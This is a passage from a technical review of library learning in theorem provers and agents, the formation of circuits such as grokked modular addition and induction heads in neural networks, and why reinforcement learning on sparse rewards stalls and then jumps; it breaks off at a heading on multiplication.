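LEGO-Prover, which Haiming Wang and colleagues published in 2024, applies the idea of a growing library to mathematics. It turns ordinary written proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover attempts problems using lemmas from the library, while its evolver proves lemmas the prover has requested and rewrites old ones to make them more widely useful. LEGO-Prover solved 45.5% of the test set of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts the language model for a proof directly, solved 38.5%.

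Wang and colleagues attributed the improvement to the library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked the published logs of successful attempts to see whether the prover had used the library. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. A search for the lemmas' names, which would also catch slightly edited copies, found only six that occurred in two solutions.

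The lemmas could still have helped indirectly, for instance as examples to imitate. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing learned on one could help with another. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. That sample is small, but TroVE, a system that writes Python functions to solve mathematics questions, showed the same pattern over 3,201 questions. It reused its learned functions in only three correct solutions, twice to test whether a number is prime and once to test for a perfect square. When the researchers blocked reuse but allowed the same number of attempts per question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

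Lemmas can also be useful in modified form, so *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models and measured how much each lemma would have to change to appear in a solution. The lemmas in the prover's prompts resembled parts of its solutions more closely than other lemmas did. But they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of two different solutions, so LEGO-Prover was making lemmas for one problem at a time.

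Extra computing power is a simpler explanation for the improvement in accuracy. Earlier comparisons gave LEGO-Prover and Draft-Sketch-Prove the same number of attempts, but LEGO-Prover also runs an evolver alongside its prover, which adds a lot of computation. One LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing power as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved with equal numbers of attempts and with equal computing power.

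| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

On an equal budget, LEGO-Prover's only lead is less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. A library might help only once it is large enough. If so, a short comparison would miss the benefit. To check, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave Draft-Sketch-Prove, the simpler method, enough extra attempts to match the cost of a full LEGO-Prover run. With both GPT-4o models, Draft-Sketch-Prove did as well or better throughout. The team could not afford the same test with o3-mini.

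### Three tests for crediting a library

A system that has a library and achieves a high score may owe the score to something else. LEGO-Prover's case suggests three measurements to make before crediting the library:

- **Reuse.** Stored items should appear in solutions to tasks other than the ones they came from. A lemma that serves a single problem is only an intermediate step.
- **Ablation.** Performance should fall when researchers remove the library and change nothing else. Items can appear in solutions without being needed, because the solver might have managed just as well without them.
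- **Equal compute.** The version without a library should have the same total budget, including what the other version spent on building its library.

Whether a library passes the third test depends on how many tasks use it. Building a library may take more effort than it saves on ten problems but less than it saves on a thousand, just as Korf's macros began to save time only with the second puzzle.

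DreamCoder does well on all three. Its sorting program calls functions that it learned from other tasks, and its performance falls without the library. Training usually takes about a day on 20 to 100 processors, or at most about one processor-day per task when there are 100 or more tasks. Ellis and colleagues ran a plain search in the starting language for 24 hours per task, so the comparison was at least roughly fair. DreamCoder did as well as the plain search or better in every domain.

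### DreamProver's smaller library

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a newer theorem prover, has much stronger evidence of reuse than LEGO-Prover. It adapts DreamCoder's cycle to Lean, another program for checking proofs. Xujie Si, who co-wrote both critiques of LEGO-Prover, also co-wrote *DreamProver*.

DreamProver starts with an empty library and practises on about 100 theorems from one area of mathematics. When it cannot prove a theorem directly, it breaks the theorem into smaller statements and tries to prove those. It then groups the statements by meaning and prompts a language model for general lemmas that would help prove the statements in each group. It keeps a lemma only if it can prove the lemma and the library has nothing similar. When the library is full, it discards the least-used lemmas. After five rounds, the library for each area has fewer than 100 lemmas, so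 the whole library fits into every prompt and the system doesn't have to select the relevant ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished libraries on new theorems, using GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model:

| Area | Theorems proved | Proofs that used the library | Lemmas used, out of all in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 104 | 71 | 35 of 41 |
| Number theory | 37 | 29 | 29 of 75 |
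| Combinatorics | 26 | 18 | 19 of 39 |

The lemmas came from separate training problems, so every use in this table transfers knowledge from one problem to another. In the inequalities library, 35 lemmas were used 93 times in total. In the other two areas, most of the useful lemmas were used only once.

In an ablation on the 154 inequality problems, DreamProver proved 104 with its library and 55 without it. A version that built its library in one pass and used LEGO-Prover's style of lemma lookup proved 61. All three used the same language model, so the way a system builds and maintains its library accounts for much of the difference. With both the repeated rounds and the grouping by meaning removed, the library grew too large and DreamProver proved 53 problems, slightly fewer than with no library.

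The evidence on compute is good but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, a system that also breaks theorems into smaller goals but doesn't keep a library. With the same general-purpose language model, DreamProver proved 167 of 303 theorems and Hilbert proved 122. DreamProver also generated about half as much text per theorem, but that figure excludes the text generated while learning the libraries. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, with learning included, DreamProver generated about as much text as Hilbert in total. In combinatorics, where the text from learning was spread over only 43 test problems, it generated about 40% more. Overall, DreamProver still proved more theorems for the same amount of generated text, although these figures leave out the compute needed to read a long list of lemmas in every prompt. Hilbert also differs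 from DreamProver in other ways, such as its use of a specialised proving model, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare the compute DreamProver uses with and without its library.

The largest improvements came in areas where language models have less knowledge. GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved none of 19 Olympiad geometry problems in 32 attempts at each, even with the relevant axioms and theorems in its prompt, while DreamProver solved seven. On hard problems from the theory of machine learning, GPT-5.3-Codex alone scored 59 out of 122 and DreamProver scored 95, but DreamProver generated more than twice as much text. Because DreamProver also breaks problems into parts, these results don't show how much the library contributed.

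Many of the lemmas are famous results that the language model had almost certainly seen in training, such as Schur's inequality and Fermat's little theorem. For these, DreamProver selected a small set of known results, stated them in a form that Lean accepts and proved them in advance. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the discovery of new concepts than DreamCoder's construction of a sorting program from a few primitive functions.

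### Skill libraries for agents

An agent that acts in the world can store skills instead of lemmas. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with reinforcement learning in Craftax, a survival game in which players must gather materials and make tools. The language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, such as making a stone pickaxe. For each skill, it specifies what the agent needs beforehand and what the skill will produce. A planner puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a separate controller for each.

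Finding a diamond takes a chain of more than ten steps. After a billion frames of play, SCALAR found one in 88% of attempts, compared with 47% for the best of six conventional reinforcement-learning systems. In a longer version of the game, SCALAR reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 9% of attempts, and the other systems never reached it.

SCALAR reuses its skills by design, since the agent must carry out the earlier ones to practise the later ones. All the systems also trained on the same number of frames. But the main experiments include no version of SCALAR that lacks only the library, and the library isn't the only difference between SCALAR and the other systems. SCALAR concentrates its training on the skills the goal requires, while the others receive rewards for every achievement in the game. Because of this narrower training, SCALAR entered the game's dungeon in only 58% of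 attempts, compared with up to 97% for the conventional systems, which had picked up fighting skills along the way.

The evidence for other agents with libraries has the same gap. A 2024 paper reported record results for DynaSaur, a general-purpose agent that writes its own tools, but DynaSaur seldom reused the tools it had made. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that its evaluation gave every system 20 steps without adjusting for the computation each step used.

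SCALAR's experiments show that an agent's success can depend heavily on a single library entry. The language model's first estimates of the materials each skill needs are often wrong, so the system corrects them using successful attempts. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this correction by changing the rules so that an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one. With the outdated requirement in its library, the agent's success rate at finding diamonds fell from 88% to 5%. After the system corrected the requirement, the rate recovered to 86%. Someone tracking only diamonds would have seen a sharp gain, although the agent already had nearly all the skills it needed.

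## How reusable parts form inside neural networks

DreamCoder's functions and LEGO-Prover's lemmas are separate entries in a library, so researchers can list them, count how often solutions use them and delete them. A neural network has only weights, which training adjusts all together. It can still learn a procedure, meaning that its weights come to carry out the same calculation on any input of the right kind. But to find that procedure, researchers have to analyze how the network works internally.

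Two cases from 2022 and 2023 shaped most of the later research: a small network that learned to add, and a pair of components that language models use to copy earlier text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support much of the original explanations of both, but also suggest that fewer abilities depend on copying than researchers first thought.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 = 17, because the count starts again after 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

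The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported it a year earlier.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds two numbers, a and b:

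1. It turns each number into an angle, which marks a position on a circle.
2. It combines the two angles into their sum, using identities from trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is highest when this angle is zero or a whole number of turns, as it is for the right answer.

The network needs more than one circle because, on a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. It uses five. Adding 1 to a number moves its position by 14/113 of a turn on the first circle and 35/113 on the second. An answer that is too large by 8 is therefore off by 112/113 of a turn on the first circle, so it lands almost back at the right position and scores 0.998 out of 1. On the second circle it is off by almost half a turn and scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores 1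 on all five circles.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. The procedure is spread across the network's input layer, its attention layer and hundreds of individual neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a different kind of network, an image-generating model, grokked modular addition with pictures in place of numbers and also relied on trigonometric identities.

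Whether macros could solve Korf's Eight Puzzle depended on how the board was described. Similarly, a network that represents the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols can only memorise their sums, but once it represents them as angles, it can find the sum of any pair with the same short calculation.

### Progress before the jump

A progress measure is a quantity that changes fairly smoothly before a sudden gain and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished network to build two, both based on loss, the standard measure of a network's prediction error. Restricted loss is the error when the network's output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it shows how well the circle method works by itself. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it shows how well the network could do by memory.

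The two measures showed three phases of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which means the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. Its ordinary loss on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs barely changed during this phase. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came in the third phase, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed what it had memorised.

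Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay pushes the network towards that method once it works. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and error on the training pairs and the unseen pairs dropped sharply at the same time.

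The circuit therefore formed gradually even though performance improved sharply, much as the amount of search a planner needs can fall steadily while its success rate jumps. But computing the measures required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) repeated these measurements on 29 transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. Every network memorised its training data within 250 steps, but the time to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs ranged from 6,500 to 21,000 steps. On average, restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before accuracy reached 95%. Accuracy had already reached 16% a thousand steps before that halfway point, so an ordinary test would also have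 shown improvement by then.

Another candidate signal, which measures how closely the network's weights resemble regular waves, gave false alarms. It can be computed without knowing the finished circuit. It rose before grokking in nearly every network that grokked, but it also rose in all seven networks that memorised the data and never generalised.

Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether compression causes grokking. DreamCoder creates its functions by compressing its solutions, so pressure to be compact might also lead a network to a general procedure. The weights did become more compact, meaning they used fewer independent directions, but the number of directions fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy. Forcing the weights to be compact from the start didn't speed up grokking, and doing so in one part of the network prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. In these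 networks, compactness seems to result from finding the general procedure.

### Heads that copy earlier text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They relate tokens to one another mainly through attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from the tokens with the most weight. The weights make up the head's attention pattern.

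An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers of the network:

- A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
- When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head matches it against these records, gives most of its weight to "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word.

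The pair works on any two tokens, including random ones that never occur together in the training text, so it is closer to a function that accepts different inputs than to a fixed macro.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was only 1–2% of the way through training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which the paper calls in-context learning. It measures this ability as the difference in error between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

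The new skill also caused mistakes. When a passage mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter" for the first time, the models predicted "Potter" less well than before, because they were now more likely to predict "Dursley" again.

Single-layer models never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that one head could use information about both a token and the one before it. Then even single-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues presented it as preliminary.

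### How much depends on copying

In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If a user lists a few countries with their capitals and then names a new country, the model will continue with that country's capital. Copying can't supply an answer that isn't in the prompt, but Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might still support this ability by matching patterns more loosely.

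In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because the two kinds of head behave somewhat alike, the researchers removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on 19 example-based tasks, while removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads.

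Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop the more general mechanism. If so, preventing a model from learning to copy should delay or weaken its ability to learn from examples.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran this experiment on models with a billion parameters. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the passage, training ignored the model's prediction of the second token. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, including nearly everything that rewards copying. The table compares the resulting model with an ordinary one. The last two rows cover 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as naming capitals or translating words.

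| Test | Ordinary training (% correct) | Copying signal removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Non-copying tasks, at the end of training | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same tasks, when no example shares the right answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Another model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, repeated random tokens 93.5% of the time, so having less to learn from does not alone explain the loss of copying. The model without the copying signal learned the other tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, and its function-vector heads still formed. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly became strong at matching earlier text, while only one head did in the model without the copying signal, and it did so gradually.

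These results are evidence against the idea that copying is a necessary stepping stone, but they don't rule out that it helps. The experiment weakened matching without eliminating it, and accuracy on the tasks was low in both models. The main comparison also used only one training run of each kind, though two more pairs of runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

### Abilities that arrive with an attention pattern

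*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other abilities also appear when a model learns where to attend. The study used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

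The team chose four simple tasks: repeating a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. The team counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the model gave that token the highest probability.

On the number-repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size but different seeds succeeded at widely varying times, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed close to zero for most of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the data can't show how sudden the change was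 within that interval.

Different prompts for the same task also had different jump times. A test that averaged many prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the same prompt through both and copied one head's attention pattern from the later model into the earlier one, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 whose patterns most increased the probability of the correct token. Copying these 16 patterns together gave the earlier model most of the later one's ability. On number repetition, the 16 patterns included a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, as the account of induction heads predicts.

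The earlier model could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right places. But when a task amounts to copying a token from the prompt, attending to the right place is most of what the task requires. The copied patterns were also specific to the prompt, so the experiment shows what the earlier model lacked on that prompt but did not give it a general skill.

#### Finding three bits among sixteen

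Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the team also built a task that does. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this a sparse-parity problem. Each output bit has its own set of three input bits, which stays the same throughout training.

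The task is hard because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who has found two of the three bits still has only an even chance of guessing the output, because the third can reverse it. Of the 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, only one improves the guess.

During training, the model's error dropped in steps separated by long flat periods, and each step came when the model learned one output bit. In the step the researchers examined, two attention heads switched from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the right input bits. The order in which a model learned the output bits depended on its random seed.

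When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus finished learning in under 1,000. Calculating whether the sum of those bits is odd or even is easy for the network, so nearly all the training time goes into finding which bits to use.

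The difficulty roughly followed the number of ways to choose which input bits each output depended on. With eight input bits, the models could learn every version of the task. With 16, the hardest versions were those in which each output depended on about half the bits, which also have the most combinations (12,870 for eight bits out of 16). With 32, the models almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

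Models with more attention heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of finding a pattern, so having more heads improves the odds. This could help explain why larger Pythia models succeed earlier. Yin and Steinhardt count 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter version and 48 in the 70-million-parameter version. But larger models differ in other ways too. All the Pythia models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary, so the results may not extend to complex skills in large systems.

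### Classes of words before single words

A learner could acquire grammar by memorising how each word behaves and generalising later, or by starting with broad classes of words. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which happens in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 450 checkpoints from its training.

Jian and Manning compared verbs of giving, such as "sell" and "grant", with verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "flee". Both can come before "to the", but the next word is usually a person or group after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed from verb to verb. Differences between the two classes appeared about 50 steps before differences between verbs of the same class. In a second pair of classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time.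 In a simple program that only counted which words occurred near each verb, differences between verbs of the same class appeared first.

The model learned its grammatical distinctions in stages, in the same order in all three training runs. Before step 100, it began to separate verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. The classes of giving verbs and motion verbs came next, and relative clauses (as in "the person that they spoke with") came last. Each stage began abruptly but could take a long time to complete. The difference between giving and motion verbs kept growing until about step 3,000.

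These classes are abstractions in the broad sense, because the model treats dozens of verbs as a single category, but their scope is limited. The model began to handle relative clauses at around step 950 with verbs such as "speak" and "meet", but only at around step 1,900 with verbs of giving. A fully general rule for relative clauses would have covered both groups at the same time. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order of the stages may also reflect how common each construction is. The study measures only the model's predictions, so it does not identify the circuits responsible.

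### Is a circuit an abstraction in the planning sense?

A macro in a planner helps solve many problems and reduces the work needed to solve later ones, and its benefit disappears when it is deleted. The same three criteria can apply to a circuit: different tasks should reuse it, it should shorten later learning, and removing it should remove the gain.

**Reuse across tasks.** The addition circuit handles every pair of numbers but performs only one task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that modular multiplication can use the same kind of waves, so in principle the two tasks could share parts. Mehendale and Chopra compared the internal representations of separately trained networks, which were simpler than transformers. After they rotated the representations to line them up, the output layer of one addition network was 96% accurate when applied to another addition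 network's representation. With a network trained on multiplication, accuracy was about 1%.

Induction heads do better on this criterion. They copy any repeated sequence, whatever the text is about, and Olsson and colleagues give examples of the same heads taking part in more abstract pattern matching. But they don't account for everything that looks like copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified separate heads that copy whole words by meaning and that models use to translate words. When the researchers removed the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

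In the Pythia models, different prompts for the same copying task relied on overlapping sets of heads, with nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues did not report the overlap between tasks, so this result shows reuse only within one task.

**Shorter later learning.** The evidence for this criterion is mixed. The change from induction heads to function-vector heads suggests that an early circuit can help a later one form, but Şahin and colleagues' model learned the later abilities on schedule with little copying. They also cite a clearer case of dependence in a different kind of language model. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that this model suddenly forms an attention structure that follows a sentence's grammar, and that it needs this structure to acquire grammatical abilities later.

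*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that models also appear to learn new facts more efficiently when those facts are related to concepts they have already learned. This fits the criterion, though it doesn't identify a particular reusable part.

Baherwani and colleagues tested this more directly by training models first on artificial sequences, such as strings of matching brackets, and then on ordinary text. These models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models that started with text, even counting the extra training. They did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only four seeds and the results differed widely between them.

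The strongest evidence comes from removal experiments. Removing its five frequencies reduces the addition network to chance accuracy, and small attention-only models lose almost all their in-context learning without induction heads. In larger models, removing induction heads damages copying but hardly affects tasks learned from examples. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns rather than removing them, so their experiment shows that the patterns were enough to produce the ability, but not that the later model would fail without them.

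Induction heads come closest to a planner's macro. For copying, they meet the first and third criteria, but nobody has clearly shown that they help a network learn other abilities faster. The addition circuit meets only the third criterion.

### The cost of finding a circuit and the cost of using it

A macro reduces the work a planner does to solve a problem, but the addition circuit doesn't reduce the network's work. The network does the same amount of calculation for each pair of numbers before and after grokking, and only its accuracy on unseen pairs changes. The heavy computation happens in training, which took thousands of passes through the data to find the circuit. With Korf's macro table, too, all of the search happens during learning.

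The experiments with attention bonuses indicate how much training a model can need to find the right attention pattern. In another artificial task, the model had to predict a row of cells in which each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, ordinary models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Models given a bonus for attending to the right cells began to improve after about 100 steps, however long the row was. For 512-cell rows, the bonus therefore shortened the plateau at least a hundredfold.

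In that experiment, the researchers supplied the pattern. A network would gain the same advantage from an abstraction only if it had already learned the pattern on another task and could apply it to the new one. Of the criteria, this kind of reuse has the least evidence.

A circuit can reduce the compute a trained model needs to solve a task with many steps, if the model can try repeatedly. Suppose a solution requires ten correct steps and a new circuit raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The model would then need about three attempts on average to produce a complete solution, compared with about a thousand before.

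## Why training on sparse rewards stalls and then jumps

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until an attempt earns a reward. This can take a long time when rewards are sparse, meaning that the model earns one only by completing the whole task correctly, as is common in mathematics and programming.

### The wait for a first success

Suppose a task takes L steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt then succeeds with probability s = p^L. Let T be the average number of attempts needed for the first success. The model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − s it fails and has to start again, so T = 1 + (1 − s)T. Solving this gives T = 1/s = 1/p^L. In the earlier example of twenty steps with an even chance at each, the average is 2^20, or about a million attempts. This is the formula for blind search, with 1/p in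 place of the branching factor and L in place of the solution length.

After the first successes, learning speeds up. A success that makes the model slightly better at every step makes a whole attempt much more likely to succeed, because the improvement compounds over the 20 steps. The model then has more successes to learn from.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average attempts per success on a 20-step task |
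|---|---|
| 50% | 1,050,000 |
| 60% | 27,000 |
| 70% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derived the speed of this process for a simplified language model. The training signal is roughly proportional to p^L × (1 − p). The first factor is how often the model earns a reward, and the second is how much room it has left to improve. (Strictly, p is the margin by which the right step is more likely than an unrelated wrong one, which is nearly the same thing when there are many possible steps.)

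The formula implies a long stall followed by a fast rise. Suppose training changes the log-odds of a correct step in proportion to this signal, and the model starts at 50% per step on a 20-step task. The model spends about 95% of the time it takes to reach 90% per step getting from 50% to 60%, and over that range it completes the task at most once in 27,000 attempts. Going from 70% to 90% takes less than half a percent of the time, although success on the whole task rises from one attempt in 1,250 to one in eight. The calculation assumes that all the steps draw on the same skill. If each success improved only the steps it contained, the feedback would be weaker.

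### The DELTA experiment

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a stall and then a jump in a real language model. The researchers built DELTA, a collection of programming problems sorted into families by solution method. One family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model must write a program that accepts only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have learned it beforehand.

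Before training, the model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, failed every test problem in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing. In each training step, the model made 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. If one attempt in a million succeeded, the first success would take about 1,400 steps on average, or roughly four days on the 16 high-end processors that the team used.

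Partial credit also failed as a replacement. The researchers rewarded each program for the share of its test cases that it passed, which let the model start learning immediately. But progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can earn a lot of partial credit without being close to correct. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

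Using the two rewards in sequence worked. After a warm-up on partial credit, the researchers switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model wrote correct programs less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole family. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate just below 1% would still produce about seven correct programs per step. The model may therefore have had successes to learn from throughout the plateau.

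The warm-up did not help with every family. On a harder set of Manufactoria problems, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on related problems could replace the warm-up, but only if they were well chosen. Sun and colleagues trained models on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Models that practised recognising colour patterns nearly mastered the original family, but those that practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them did not, presumably because that skill has little to do with finding a sequence.

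To test how far such learning transfers, the team trained the same model on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. The table shows how often the trained model's programs were fully correct on new problems.

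| Test problems | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| As difficult as the training problems | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two trained skills combined, such as gravity and a moving box | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | Near 0% |

The model almost never solved the combined problems before training, and its training included no examples of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine easily here because a programmer can join two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

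Steady improvement at each step would also produce the jump seen on the Manufactoria puzzles, as the waiting-time formula shows. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but they did not look inside the model for a new mechanism. The results on combined problems are better evidence that the model learned reusable parts.

### Smooth ladders and large gaps

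Training sets for reasoning models usually mix easy and hard problems. Huang and colleagues worked out how the mix affects the stall. In their theoretical task, the model receives a starting state and a list of L instructions, each of which changes the state, and must work out the final state. The model can already carry out any single instruction. It has to learn where to look in the list at each step, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. The argument runs as follows:

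1. On a short list, even an untrained model gives the right instruction a fair share of its attention, so it sometimes succeeds by following the steps. It can learn short tasks from the final reward alone.
2. On a long list, the training signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The few rewards come mostly from lucky guesses at the final state, which don't indicate where the model should have looked.
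3. Both kinds of task use the same lookup skill, so practice on short lists also helps with long ones. It helps less as the lists get longer, because more instructions compete for attention. If the model gives the right instruction 90% of its attention on a list of five, the same strength of preference gives it 72% on a list of 15 and 51% on a list of 35.
4. As the model masters the short tasks, it makes fewer mistakes on them and has less to learn from them.

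Progress therefore depends on whether the model can start learning from tasks of the next length before it stops learning from those of the previous length. If each length in the mix is only a few times the one before, these periods overlap, and the shorter tasks keep improving the lookup skill until the model starts to learn from the longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this a relay.

If the gap is large, the model masters the short tasks while its success on the long ones is still down to chance. Training on the short tasks still improves the lookup skill, but very slowly, because the model almost never gets them wrong. The success rate on the long tasks stays flat through this period and then rises sharply. Huang and colleagues proved that success on the long task takes far longer to reach 1% than to rise from 1% to 99%. The plateaus account for most of the training time, much as the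 widest gap between Korf's stepping stones determined how hard the stream was to cross.

The barrier comes from rewarding only the final result. Huang and colleagues also proved that training with the correct answer at every step succeeds on long tasks from the start.

In a small simulation of the task, a model trained only on five-step problems learned them quickly, while models trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems made almost no progress. When one model trained on all three lengths, it learned the shorter problems first, which helped it learn the longer ones. When a model trained on a mix of five-step and 35-step problems, its success rate on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout.

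#### Multiplication with real models

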